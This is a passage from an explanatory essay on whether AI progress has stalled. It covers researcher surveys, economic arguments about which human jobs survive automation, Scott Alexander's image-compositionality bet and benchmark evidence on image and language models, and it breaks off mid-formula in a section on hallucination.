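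In March 2025, the survey behind the AAAI report found that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* puts the number of respondents at 475. The AI researcher Teun van der Weij notes that 67% of them were academics and 19% worked in companies. Respondents could choose which topics to answer, and only 31% answered the questions on embodied AI, so fewer than 475 people may have answered the question about scaling.

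The "dead end" in the headline also goes further than the survey question, which was about AGI, not whether models would keep improving. Someone who expected ten more years of rapid progress, ending just short of human ability, could still have answered "very unlikely". Yann LeCun made a similarly limited forecast in the same period, saying that "just scaling up" language models would not lead to human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). That leaves open how good they might become. The Decoder also reports that 60% of respondents thought human-like reasoning would need methods that are at least half symbolic, which fits Marcus's view of the design.

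A second round of claims that AI had reached a plateau followed the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. Newport judged it slightly better than earlier models for some uses and worse for others. More than 4,000 users signed a petition for the return of GPT-4o, and Marcus called the new model "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". Newport compared pretraining to building a car and later training to tuning it. In his comparison, GPT-3 was a sedan and GPT-4 a sports car, but companies had since been tuning the cars they already had. He asked whether AI was already about as good as it would get for a while.

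### What happened next

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, as Fortune (2026) reports. The Navier–Stokes result came in September and the Riemann proof in November. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster also announced a stronger solution to Navier–Stokes, as the journalist Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The top score on FrontierMath more than doubled in the first nine months of 2026.

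These results show that AI was still improving in 2024 and 2025. They are much weaker evidence against the argument about checkable answers, because the most striking results are in mathematics, where a program can often check the work.

Many of the plateau claims confused the idea that scaling up pretraining would not be enough with the idea that progress would stop. The sceptics may well have been right about pretraining. Many of the largest gains since 2024 have come from reinforcement learning and test-time compute, although the scores of Anthropic's Mythos suggest that bigger pretraining runs still help. Leading developers no longer rely on pretraining alone, so nobody may ever find out how far it could have gone by itself.

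The prediction that progress would stop has so far been wrong. Newport's car analogy shows how easily people could infer it from a stall in pretraining. Tuning a finished car brings only modest gains, so if pretraining had stalled and only tuning remained, large improvements should have ended. Yet o1, which did far better than GPT-4 on hard science questions, was a tuned version of an existing OpenAI model.

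By late 2026 Marcus was putting more weight on whether AI is general, reliable and profitable. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* he acknowledges an argument that things are improving, but doubts that they will improve fast enough to justify the trillions of dollars invested. He still finds the models poor at following instructions, and after the Riemann proof he wrote that people could not trust them for many applications, though he allows that some future AI may be better.

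In *The AI Illusion*, the speech researcher Roberto Pieraccini (2026) also objects to the claims people make about AI, though he accepts that the technology is powerful and improving every month. In the 1990s he was among those who promised that natural spoken conversation with machines was a few years away, and they went on promising it for decades. People can now hold such conversations, but getting there took nearly thirty more years and a completely different technology.

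## The arguments over whether niches for human work will shrink

If AI keeps improving, people will lose some kinds of work faster than others. Better models directly remove only the niches that exist because AI does the work worse than people. They have less effect on niches that exist because people cost less, because a law or the risk of a lawsuit discourages the use of AI, or because buyers want a person.

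### What protects a niche

A niche that exists only because of a flaw in AI will disappear when the flaw is fixed. In *What will creative writers do once AI slop stops being slop?*, Rodriguez (2025) thinks that AI's often bland and clumsy prose, which makes many writers feel safe, will probably protect them only temporarily. ("Slop" means careless AI-made content.) AI already turns rough notes into fluent text, and Rodriguez expects it to become good at inventing plots and characters too. Writers whose clients want only clean prose will lose those clients once models produce it reliably.

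People still do some work that machines can already do, because the machines cost more. The economist Daniel Susskind points out in *What Will Remain for People to Do* that robots can fold laundry more productively than people, but are so expensive that hiring a cleaner makes more sense. A better model doesn't end this kind of niche if it also costs more. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), which models the automation of vision tasks, argues that firms will seldom gain from systems that outperform people, because costs rise very steeply with capability.

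But the cost of a fixed level of ability tends to fall as chips and methods improve, so this protection can disappear even if models get no smarter. *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) gives an extreme example: if replacing a unit of human labour cost $1 billion, and the cost halved every two years, it would fall to $1,000 in about 40 years.

Legal protection is different because a rule stays in force even when models improve. Susskind lists weapons, criminal sentences and life-or-death medical decisions among the cases where people want a human to stay in control. Better models may still weaken the reasons for a rule. A more accurate machine would weaken the case for a human judge if people want one because they think humans judge more accurately, but not if they think that only a person can be held responsible for a sentence. A rule may also protect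 less work than it appears to. Where the law requires only a doctor's signature, one doctor could sign for far more patients than before.

Chess shows how a niche that depends on AI being worse can vanish while one that depends on people's tastes survives. After losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov promoted "centaur chess", in which a human and a machine team up, and for a time such teams could beat a machine alone. But in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero trained itself for a day and then played 100 games against the best chess program without losing any. Susskind doubts that a human partner now adds anything. Yet by 2022, chess between people was more popular than it had been for fifty years.

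### The case for shrinking

In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape that is slowly flooding. The lowlands were tasks such as arithmetic and rote memorisation, and the water had covered them decades earlier, driving out human calculators and record clerks. By 1998 it had reached the foothills, where Moravec put chess and theorem proving. The high peaks were locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction, which he expected the water to cover within another half century. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how far the water has since risen over theorem proving.

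People have often tried to identify work that machines would not take over. Economists used to distinguish routine tasks, which people can reduce to explicit rules, from non-routine ones, which depend on know-how that nobody can fully put into words. Medical diagnosis seemed safe because doctors could not spell out how they made their judgements. Then developers built systems that diagnose some conditions without needing that explanation, by comparing a photograph with many thousands of others. Susskind concludes that assuming machines will gradually take on more tasks is better than looking for a fixed boundary.

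AI can also take over work before it does the work well. Suppose an advertising agency needs a rough picture to plan a film. A storyboard artist charges $500 for a picture worth $700 to the agency, while a model makes one worth $300 for $1. The agency gains $200 by hiring the artist and $299 by using the model, so it uses the model. This works only when mistakes cost little. If a $1 piece of AI tax advice has a 2% chance of causing a $50,000 mistake, the average loss is $1,000, so an accountant who charges $500 and rarely makes mistakes is the better choice.

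AI can take over a step in a job even when a person does that step more cheaply. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) shows this in a model of jobs as sequences of steps. When AI does several steps in a row, a person needs to check only the final result, but if a person does one of the middle steps, someone also has to check the AI's work before that step. Depending on the neighbouring steps, leaving the whole sequence to AI can therefore be cheaper, however large the person's advantage on that one step.

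Moravec's landscape metaphor leaves out cost, law and taste. It also implies that the range of human work is fixed, and many economists object that this range keeps growing.

### New tasks and the steps that remain

*Tasks at Work* (2026) describes how technology takes tasks away from people through automation but also gives them new ones. New tasks have mattered a great deal in the past. Korinek and Juelfs cite an estimate that 63.5% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. The economics writer Noah Smith, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, gives digital media marketing and dance therapy as examples.

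The objection is that earlier machines could not do the new tasks. People moved to mental work when engines replaced muscle, and to more varied mental work when computers took over repetitive calculation. AGI that could do both physical and mental work could also do whatever work people invent next. Korinek and Juelfs accept that markets can always create jobs if wages fall far enough, so they reject the fallacy that the amount of work is fixed. But they worry that the new jobs might not pay enough to live on.

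People may also keep the part of a job that AI can't do, and that part may become more valuable. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". The economist Joshua Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026), asks when this would be good for workers. Part of the answer comes from the O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, in which a product depends on several essential steps and a weak one reduces the value of all the others.

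Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, find that workers' income can rise under partial automation because they can use the freed time to do their remaining tasks better. For example, suppose the value of a lawyer's service is the quality of the paperwork multiplied by the quality of the strategy. A busy lawyer who scores 0.8 on paperwork and 0.5 on strategy provides a service worth 0.4. If AI does the paperwork equally well, and the lawyer uses the free time to raise the strategy score to 0.9, the service is worth 0.72. Gans and Goldfarb also warn that when a job's tasks depend on each other, studies that simply add up the automatable ones will overstate how many workers AI displaces.

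Even if the remaining step gains value, fewer people may do it. If AI does 90% of the work on each case, it takes ten times as many cases to keep every lawyer busy. Demand might grow that much, since a lower price brings in people who could not afford a lawyer before. Whether it does depends on elasticity, which measures how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose the price falls tenfold along with the labour. With a constant elasticity of 1.5, demand grows about 32-fold and employment roughly triples. With an elasticity of 0.5, demand only triples and about two thirds of the jobs disappear. Gans mentions bank tellers after the arrival of cash machines as a case where work was reorganised and demand grew, but that combination is not guaranteed elsewhere.

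A niche can also employ more people while paying them less. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Software took over the simpler parts of the accounting clerks' work, so the job came to need more expertise, fewer people qualified and pay rose. Inventory systems took over the harder parts of the inventory clerks' work, which opened the job to more people and lowered its pay.

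The main weakness of this argument, which economists call the bottleneck argument, is that firms are tempted to automate a human step when it is valuable. The economist Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, adds that jobs made up of only a few tasks are especially at risk, because introducing AI into a firm is expensive and the firm gains more if it can automate the whole job. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that computers can eventually do all work and that computing power grows without limit. He proves that the economy then automates every bottleneck, meaning every kind of work that growth depends on. Until that happens, people whose work is hard to automate may earn very high wages, partly by luck, but their pay drops once AI can do that work.

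Smith describes a similar result from a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. If a few tasks remain that only people can do, wages can rise without limit, but if machines take over the last of those tasks, wages suddenly fall. The bottleneck argument is therefore much better evidence about the years of partial automation than about the years after.

### Paying for a person

Imas thinks that some niches will last because customers are paying partly for the human. In *What will be scarce?* (2026) he gives the example of Starbucks, whose coffee is easy to make by machine. After automating more of the work and cutting staff, the company decided this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. He calls such work the relational sector and includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality and art. These fields already employ nearly 50 million people in the United States.

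His argument that this sector will grow depends on what people buy as they get richer. In 1900 about 40% of American workers farmed, and now fewer than 2% do, although the country produces far more food. Food became cheap and people could eat only so much, so they spent the rest of their income on other things. Imas cites a study by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, which attributes over 75% of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and most of the remainder to changes in prices. If AI makes ordinary goods cheap, he expects people to spend more of their income on things that need a human.

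He also expects AI-made goods to be poor substitutes when buyers want something exclusive. In an experiment he ran with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints after reading how much AI had contributed to them. Being the only copy raised the value of human-made prints by 44%, but of AI-made prints by only 21%. The experiment measured how much more people would pay for exclusivity, not what share of their income they would spend on human art. It also depended on telling bidders who or what had made each print.

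The history of painting gives some support to both sides. In *Someday we will all be artists*, Imas recalls that photography, introduced to the public in 1839, took over the niche for accurate likenesses and put many portrait painters out of work. Other painters found a new niche in selling a personal way of seeing, which a camera could not offer, and Impressionism and many later movements followed. A reader of the essay replied that the comparison understates AI's effect, because photography automated only depiction, while AI also automates drafting, style and technical skill. More people might then make art, but fewer would stand out as artists.

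Korinek and Juelfs use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that depend on buyers preferring people. They say these jobs need buyers who can tell a person from a machine, still prefer the person when the machine does better work, and have enough money to pay.

Buyers often fail to tell AI work from human work. A May 2026 column in The Irish Times describes a study in which people thought worse of a message's sender when they learned that AI had written it, but did not suspect AI when nobody told them. AI could therefore undercut human workers even among customers who would gladly pay for human work. Live performance avoids this problem, and some illustrators now film themselves working to prove that they made their pictures.

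A preference for people may also give way when the stakes are high. Restrepo asks whether a parent would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacks a human touch. Few would, although many might still want a nurse in the room. Susskind thinks AI can learn to recognise what someone feels but can't share the feeling unless it becomes conscious. That would protect work such as sitting with a dying person, where the point is to be understood by someone who also feels.

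Money may be the hardest condition to meet. The column in The Irish Times warns that if most of the gains from AI go to a small group of owners, large numbers of people could be competing to please that group. Imas himself doesn't claim that workers' total share of income will hold up, and he thinks his argument fits rich countries better than countries that depend on making goods for them.

The economist Philip Trammell disputes the prediction that richer societies will spend a larger share of their income on people. In a comment on Imas's essay, he says the rich have probably spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages. Society has become hundreds of times richer since then, yet it spends almost none of its income on performers, presumably because inventors keep giving people new things to buy. Imas blames the decline of artisans on tight household budgets, which pushed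 people toward cheap factory goods, and thinks spending will shift back once people have enough of those goods. Whether it does will depend on how many attractive new products AI creates, which can't be inferred from what billionaires buy today.

### Comparative advantage and pay

Another argument for lasting niches holds even if AI is better than people at everything and buyers don't care who does the work. It relies on comparative advantage, which belongs to whoever gives up the least of other goods to produce a given one. Suppose an AI can write 100 contracts or give 10 lessons in an hour, while a person can write one contract or give one lesson. The AI is far better at both, but it gives up 10 contracts for every lesson, while a person gives up only one. People therefore have the comparative advantage in lessons, and AI has it in contracts.

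Suppose an AI works for one hour and people work for ten hours in total. If the AI teaches and the people write contracts, they produce 10 lessons and 10 contracts. If they swap, they produce 10 lessons and 100 contracts.

Both sides can share this gain. If one lesson trades for five contracts, a person who teaches for an hour gets five contracts instead of the one they could have written. The AI's owner gets a lesson for five contracts instead of giving up ten. Any rate between one and ten contracts per lesson leaves both better off. Susskind makes the same point with the footballer Lionel Messi, who should still play football and leave the knitting to others even if he were also the world's fastest knitter.

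In this example, however, the price of AI limits the teacher's pay. An AI lesson takes a tenth of an AI hour, so nobody will pay more than the price of that time for an equally good lesson from a person. If an AI hour costs $500, a human lesson can earn at most $50. At $20 an hour the limit is $2, and at $1 it is ten cents. A person would earn even less for writing a contract, which takes an AI a hundredth of an hour. At each of these prices, people still have the comparative advantage in lessons and can find work.

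Low pay would matter less if everything else became equally cheap. At the limit, one lesson buys ten contracts, whatever an AI hour costs. But teachers also need food and somewhere to live, and cheap computing may do little to lower the price of land. If a day's food costs $10, a teacher earning $2 a lesson must teach for five hours to buy it. At ten cents a lesson, it would take 100 hours. Korinek and Juelfs explain that trade theorists usually take a country's workers as given and don't consider whether those workers earn enough to live on.

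Smith is more optimistic because he doubts that AI time will be so cheap. In his example, a unit of computing can produce $1,000 by doing an hour of a doctor's work or $2,000 by doing an hour of an engineer's, while a human doctor produces $200. Using the AI as a doctor would give up $1,000, so the human keeps the job. When readers objected that computing would become abundant, he replied that abundance makes society richer and so raises demand for AI. That demand would keep AI time from becoming free, but it might not keep it expensive. If there were enough computing for all the engineering worth $2,000 an hour, the next unit would go to something less valuable, perhaps medicine.

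Smith's argument also requires a limit on AI that doesn't apply to people, such as a shortage of chips. A shortage of energy or land wouldn't meet this condition, because people need them too. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but when motor vehicles arrived, the city land and human care that horses needed became more valuable in other uses. When reposting the essay in 2026, Smith added that governments may need to restrict data centres so that AI doesn't take too much of the land and energy people need.

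Restrepo's conclusion falls between those of the optimists and the pessimists. Suppose that economic growth depends on lessons. If AI only wrote contracts and people gave all the lessons, contracts would keep multiplying while the number of lessons stayed fixed. It would eventually be profitable to have AI teach too, and a person would then earn exactly as much for a lesson as the computing needed for AI to give it would cost. People might keep work that growth doesn't depend on, such as crafts or fine dining, but it would pay less than the cost of automating it.

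In Restrepo's model, the value of computing settles above zero, so wages stop growing but don't vanish. Total wages end up at least as high as before AGI, he argues, because otherwise people could do better by moving to a zone without AI and working as before. Workers' share of total income still shrinks towards zero, because computing keeps growing and the number of people does not. Restrepo warns that the argument about wages fails if AI uses up a limited resource that human workers also need.

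In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell likewise finds that the simplest models predict higher wages once machines can do everything, though he thinks wages could also fall to zero.

A limited resource is central to the pessimistic case that Matthew Barnett makes in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). He starts from a standard formula for an economy's output:

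Y = A·L^a·K^b

In the equation Y = A·L^a·K^b, Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour and K is capital such as factories and roads. The exponents a and b set how much output responds to labour and to capital. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which is a·A·L^(a−1)·K^b. AGI that can replace people acts like a huge increase in L. If a is 0.6 and labour grows tenfold while capital and technology stay fixed, the wage falls by about 60%.

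Capital would probably grow too, and if a and b add up to 1, a tenfold rise in both labour and capital leaves the wage unchanged. But land can't grow in the same way. If the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, the same tenfold rise lowers the wage by about 21%. Technology would have to improve by about 26% to offset that fall. Barnett thinks AI may well speed up invention enough to offset it for many years, but not forever, because physics limits how productive anything can become. When progress slows, AI could outbid people for land and energy.

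He estimates about a one in three chance that within 20 years wages will fall below what a person needs to survive, and a two in three chance that they will within 100. These are guesses informed by the model, not results from it. They cover only wages, and people could still live well on dividends, government payments or charity.

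## Evidence from image models

In June 2022, Scott Alexander and his reader Vitor made a three-year bet on whether image models would overcome their poor compositionality. When Alexander asked DALL-E 2 for a red sphere on a blue cube, with a yellow pyramid to the right and everything on a green table, it drew most of the shapes and colours but combined them wrongly. Vitor thought this flaw was fundamental to how such systems work, while Alexander expected ordinary progress to remove it.

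### The bet and its judges

They agreed on five prompts:

- a woman in a library, in stained glass, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat
- a digital picture of a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- a 3D image of an astronaut in space, holding a fox that has lipstick on
- a pixel-art farmer who stands in a cathedral and holds a red basketball

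On June 1, 2025, the best available model would generate ten images for each prompt. A prompt would pass if at least one image was right in every detail, and Alexander would win $100 if three passed. The writer Gwern would settle any dispute. Robots could replace people in the images because some models would not draw people.

| Model and date of test | Judge | Raven | Cat | Llama | Fox | Basketball |
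|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2, June 2022 | Alexander | no | no | no | no | no |
| Imagen, September 2022 | Alexander | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Imagen, same pictures | Surge AI | no | yes | split | no | no |
| DALL-E 3, January 2024 | Surge AI | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Midjourney, January 2024 | Surge AI | no | no | no | no | no |
| Imagen 3, December 2024 | Alexander | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
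| ChatGPT 4o, June 2025 | Alexander, Gwern | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

DALL-E 2 usually drew the right things but combined them in the most familiar way, such as by putting the lipstick on the astronaut. Three months later, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander announced that he had already won the bet with Google's Imagen. Surge AI, a company that pays people to rate AI output, showed the pictures to ten raters. Nine accepted the best cat picture. They split evenly on the llama, partly because some saw a globe where the bell should have been, and none thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait until 2025.

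Surge AI had also asked people to guess the prompts from the pictures, and nobody who saw the basketball picture mentioned a cathedral. Mowshowitz agrees in *2023 prediction evaluations* that Imagen had not won, but points out that guessing a prompt from a picture is a very different standard from checking whether the picture matches it.

Alexander had predicted that within a year or two OpenAI would release a DALL-E 3, much bigger but otherwise basically the same, which would solve all these problems. The model came on time, but Surge AI's Edwin Chen reported in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (2024) that it passed only two prompts. The 85 people who answered Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) had put the chance of a win in 2023 at 90%. Traders on another prediction market still put it at 62%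 while they waited for Chen's verdict. Chen remained confident that a model would win by 2025.

By Alexander's own count, Imagen 3 got the required three passes in December 2024, but he could not reach Chen to confirm it. ChatGPT 4o then got all five prompts right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, after deciding that the basketball counted as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

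### What the win measured

The best-of-ten rule was generous to the models. If a model draws a prompt correctly with probability p, and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one correct picture in ten is 1 − (1 − p)^10. For p = 1/15, that is about 50%, so a model that got every prompt wrong 14 times out of 15 would have had roughly an even chance of winning the bet. The rule also hid large differences between prompts. DALL-E 3 passed both the cat and the farmer prompts, but nine of its ten cat pictures were correct, compared with only two of its ten farmer pictures. This may not matter to a person who can choose among ten pictures, but software that uses the first one would usually get an incorrect picture of the farmer.

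ChatGPT 4o did much better than the rule required. A model that was right half the time would get all five prompts right on the first try only about 3% of the time, so the flaw had largely disappeared on these five prompts.

This is evidence against Vitor's view that a solution would need something like general intelligence, unless the prompts were too easy to test that view. But Alexander's forecast that the solution would be a bigger model of the same kind did not come true. DALL-E 2 made pictures by removing noise. *LogicVal* (Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama, 2026) describes OpenAI's later GPT Image models as autoregressive, meaning they build a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. GPT-Image-1, the first of these, is the image model in ChatGPT 4o. The flaw was not inherent to AI art, but the bet can't show how much of the improvement came from the new design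 and how much from size or better data.

### Requests the models had not seen

Marcus denied that five well-known prompts could show that a model had mastered compositionality, and he tried new prompts on the winning model. One was for five characters on a stage, including a five-legged dog, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. Marcus reports that the model failed this prompt four times in a row. In the first picture, the bear had two heads and the bicycle still had one wheel.

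Marcus's request tests more than compositionality. Bicycles in training pictures nearly always have wheels and dogs four legs, so a model could fail by counting badly or by reproducing those usual features. Marcus was also looking for failures, so his examples show that the flaw still existed but not how common it was.

Abraham and colleagues provide a better measure, because they used a program to generate hundreds of new prompts and counted every result. Each prompt asks for a scene of three to nine simple coloured shapes that meets certain conditions, such as every cube having a sphere behind it. Two of the researchers checked the pictures by eye. Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image succeeded on 85% of prompts with one condition, 48% with three and 20% with six. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 succeeded on 58%, 20% and 0%.

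Some of this decline is expected because the probabilities of meeting each condition multiply. If a model meets each condition 58% of the time, and its failures are independent, it will meet three about 20% of the time and six about 4% of the time, which is close to GPT-Image-2's results. By the same calculation, Gemini's success rate should have fallen from 85% to only 61% and 38%, but it fell further. Extra conditions therefore seem to make each other harder to meet, though each of these levels had only 25 prompts and chance may explain part of the gap.

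Gemini's success also depended on the type of condition. It succeeded at least 91% of the time when a condition concerned single objects, but only 53% of the time on rules such as allowing only red objects to stand to the right of another object. It recognised only 23% of the prompts with contradictory conditions, although the researchers had told it to return an empty scene for these. The models can probably do better than these scores suggest, since the researchers used cheaper settings and generated one picture per prompt.

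Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), in *GenOlympiad*, give examples of requests that have become easy. They wanted prompts that the best image models fail, so they listed some that looked hard but that GPT-Image-2 could already draw. One, more elaborate than anything in the bet, was a still life of exactly eight objects, with a red cup to the left of a blue book, a pink eraser inside a white bowl and six other relations. Yet GPT-Image-2 failed when they asked for 37 red sweets, well spread out on a wooden table, and nothing else.

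The failure with the sweets fits Marcus's prediction that simple requests would keep exposing failures, although this request depends more on counting than on putting parts together. It doesn't fit Alexander's comparison of the models' remaining failures to a person's trouble remembering a long request, because this request is short and a patient person could carry it out.

*GenOlympiad* has 801 prompts, and a picture scores only if it meets all the hard conditions. GPT-Image-1 scored 5.2 out of 100, GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9, and Nano Banana Pro (Gemini-3-Pro-Image) scored 23.9, the highest of the image models. The scores are low largely because Hu and colleagues kept prompts that several leading models had failed. On GenEval, an older test of simple combinations, recent models score about 90%.

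Alexander guessed in 2025 that models would overcome such failures by planning a picture, drawing part of it and checking it against the prompt. There is now some evidence that planning helps. When a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the prompts first, GPT-Image-2.5's score rose from 14.9 to 33.0. GPT-6 Astra, which drew by writing code, reached 40.5, though its pictures were less attractive. Rewriting helped most when the model had to work something out before drawing, such as how 23 dice could add up to 131. But with rewriting, the score on perspective and other spatial problems fell from 18.4 to 12.5.

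### Counting, clocks, lettering and hands

Counting caused most of GPT-Image-2's failures in *LogicVal*. Every prompt stated how many objects the scene should contain. When Abraham and colleagues ignored that number, GPT-Image-2's success on single conditions rose from 58% to 83%, while Gemini's rose only from 85% to 89%. A major flaw in one company's model may therefore be minor in another's.

Image models' errors with clocks show how a flaw can come from training pictures. Advertisements nearly always show watches set to 10:10, and image models reproduce that time. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked 52 models for pictures of three identical clocks. When the prompt gave no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the pictures. When the prompt specified 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, two thirds of the pictures from the 20 current models had at least one wrong clock. *Continuous Angular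 Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) found the same bias when the requested times varied, with 47% of the clocks from Google's Nano Banana showing 10:10.

Cazzaniga found that, without a new model, adding a drawing of a dial with the hands in the right place raised the share of fully correct pictures to three quarters. The models can therefore usually draw hands at unusual angles, but they have trouble converting a written time into the right angles.

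Garbled lettering used to be one of the best-known signs of an AI picture, but image models now render text much better. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) lists GPT-Image-1's scores as 86 out of 100 for text and 73 for scenes with several relations. Models still fail at harder tasks more often than not. In *GenOlympiad*, which includes tasks such as a page of twelve lines that all end in "-ation", Nano Banana Pro scored only 41.5 for text, its best category.

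It is harder to judge how well image models draw hands. *ArtifactLens* (2026) compares five collections of labelled faults in AI pictures, and hand faults are the most common in every one. *SalArt-VQA* (2026) also found that the faults it kept from Midjourney pictures were most often in hands and limbs. Neither result shows how often current models draw a bad hand, because a model that did so once in a thousand pictures could still make more mistakes with hands than with anything else.

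### Reading pictures

A model that misreads pictures can't reliably check its own drawings. Marcus noticed that ChatGPT 4o misdescribed the mistakes in pictures it had just made. Hu and colleagues found the same problem when they used a model as a judge. On 117 hard questions about pictures, its answers matched people's 68% of the time. When their system first marked the relevant objects with boxes and lines, agreement rose to 91.5%.

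*Humanity's First Exam* tests models on reading pictures, not drawing them. Kelly and colleagues had an AI judge sort the wrong answers of 18 models by cause, and it classed 73% as errors of visual perception. A second AI judge put the share at 72%. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths, at 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects, at 23%. Of 303 counting failures, 173 were near misses, such as an answer that was off by one.

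Extra reasoning barely helps with these errors, as Gemini 4 Carbon's scores at low and high effort showed. This is probably because a model can reason only about what it has detected in the picture, so more steps won't recover a mug it missed. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive judgements about pictures, supports this explanation. Of 8,573 failures by 24 models, 53% came from visual perception and only 5% from abstract reasoning.

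The flaw looks much worse on some tests than on others. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), all eight models in the original comparison failed 62% of the counting questions in all three runs, though GPT-6 Astra was only added later. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra did better than people at judging where things are. On questions about relations, such as which object is closer, it scored 94% and people scored 87%. On questions such as how many objects are near another, it scored 86% and people scored 71%. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is rough.

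Newer versions of a model have improved far more than extra reasoning would suggest. On the visual sets of *Humanity's First Exam*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 30.5% of the questions correctly on every attempt, and Fable 5.2 answered 62%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra managed 74%, and GPT-6.2 Astra 90%. The scores don't show what the developers changed, but they are evidence against the idea that visual perception has stopped improving.

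## Evidence from language models

Complaints about how models handle text are older than most complaints about how they read pictures, so there are more early measurements to compare with current ones. Critics have treated weak mathematics, a lack of common sense, invented facts, unreliability and poor judgement as lasting limits of language models. The models have overcome some of these weaknesses much more completely than others.

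### Mathematics

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced MATH, a collection of 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. A program can mark each final answer by checking whether it exactly matches the correct one. The large language models of 2021 solved about 5% of the problems. The paper reported that scores rose so slowly with model size that simply building bigger models would be impractical. It said strong results would probably need new algorithms.

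Five years later, models did well on much harder problems. On the Olympiad-level problems in *MathNet* (2026), which come from competitions in 47 countries, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 69.3%. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann results followed that autumn.

The 5% therefore did not indicate a permanent limit. But the 2021 researchers were partly right about size, since these results also relied on reinforcement learning and test-time compute.

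By the standard of a competent person, language models no longer seem prone to silly mistakes in simple exercises, a flaw that even a model able to help prove a famous conjecture might have. *Humanity's First Exam* has sets of questions on calculation and rule-following, with tasks such as adding up money or reversing a string of letters. Kelly and colleagues found that GPT-6.2 Astra got every answer right in 98.3% of these sets, and Claude Fable 5.2 in 83.3%. On a single try, human testers got 76% of the candidate questions in this category right, while the 18 models averaged 98% on the original questions that made it into the exam. The comparison is rough because the two groups of questions differ.

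### Common sense

Marcus published his test questions to show that GPT-2 and GPT-3 did not understand how the world works. In one, a thirsty person with a cold has poured a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and can't smell whether it is all right. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies. When Scott Alexander retried some of the questions in 2022, a newer version of GPT-3 got most of them right.

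Repeating those questions now would show little, because newer models' training data probably includes them. *Humanity's First Exam* is a better test because it uses new questions and keeps about 80% of them private. Its category for reasoning and language covers everyday physics, cause and effect, sarcasm and questions about things that never happened. Three models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, each got every answer right in 16 of the 18 sets (88.9%).

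One remaining kind of mistake closely resembles what Marcus complained about. If someone changes the key detail of a well-known riddle, a model may give the textbook answer to the original. Such answers, together with those that accept a false premise, made up 8% of all wrong answers in the exam and less than 1% of the 18 models' answers overall, on questions that people had chosen because they made models fail. People make similar mistakes. When the researchers asked about an event that had never happened, three of four human testers named a real treaty.

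Models depend heavily on reasoning to avoid such errors. Across the whole exam, Gemini 3.6 Flash got every answer right in only 8% of the sets with no reasoning steps, compared with 44.7% at its high effort setting. A little reasoning produced most of that gain. The best models therefore make almost no common-sense errors in text when they work through a question, but a small model that answers at once can still make many.

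### Invented facts

A hallucination is a false statement that a model confidently presents as true. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek's V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Some researchers think that models will always hallucinate. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that fundamental limits and imperfect data guarantee a baseline rate of hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can agree with the truth on every possible input. But this doesn't rule out a very low rate. A model that invented one fact in a billion answers would be consistent with the proof.

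Hallucination begins in pretraining, which teaches a model to imitate text that contains many facts with no pattern. A model can often guess how to spell an unfamiliar word from similar words, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. Kalai and colleagues show what follows by using the model as a judge. They take a mixture of statements, half true and half false, and count the model as accepting a statement if it gives it more than a certain probability. Apart from two correction terms, they prove that

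share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × share of the mixture that the model misjudges

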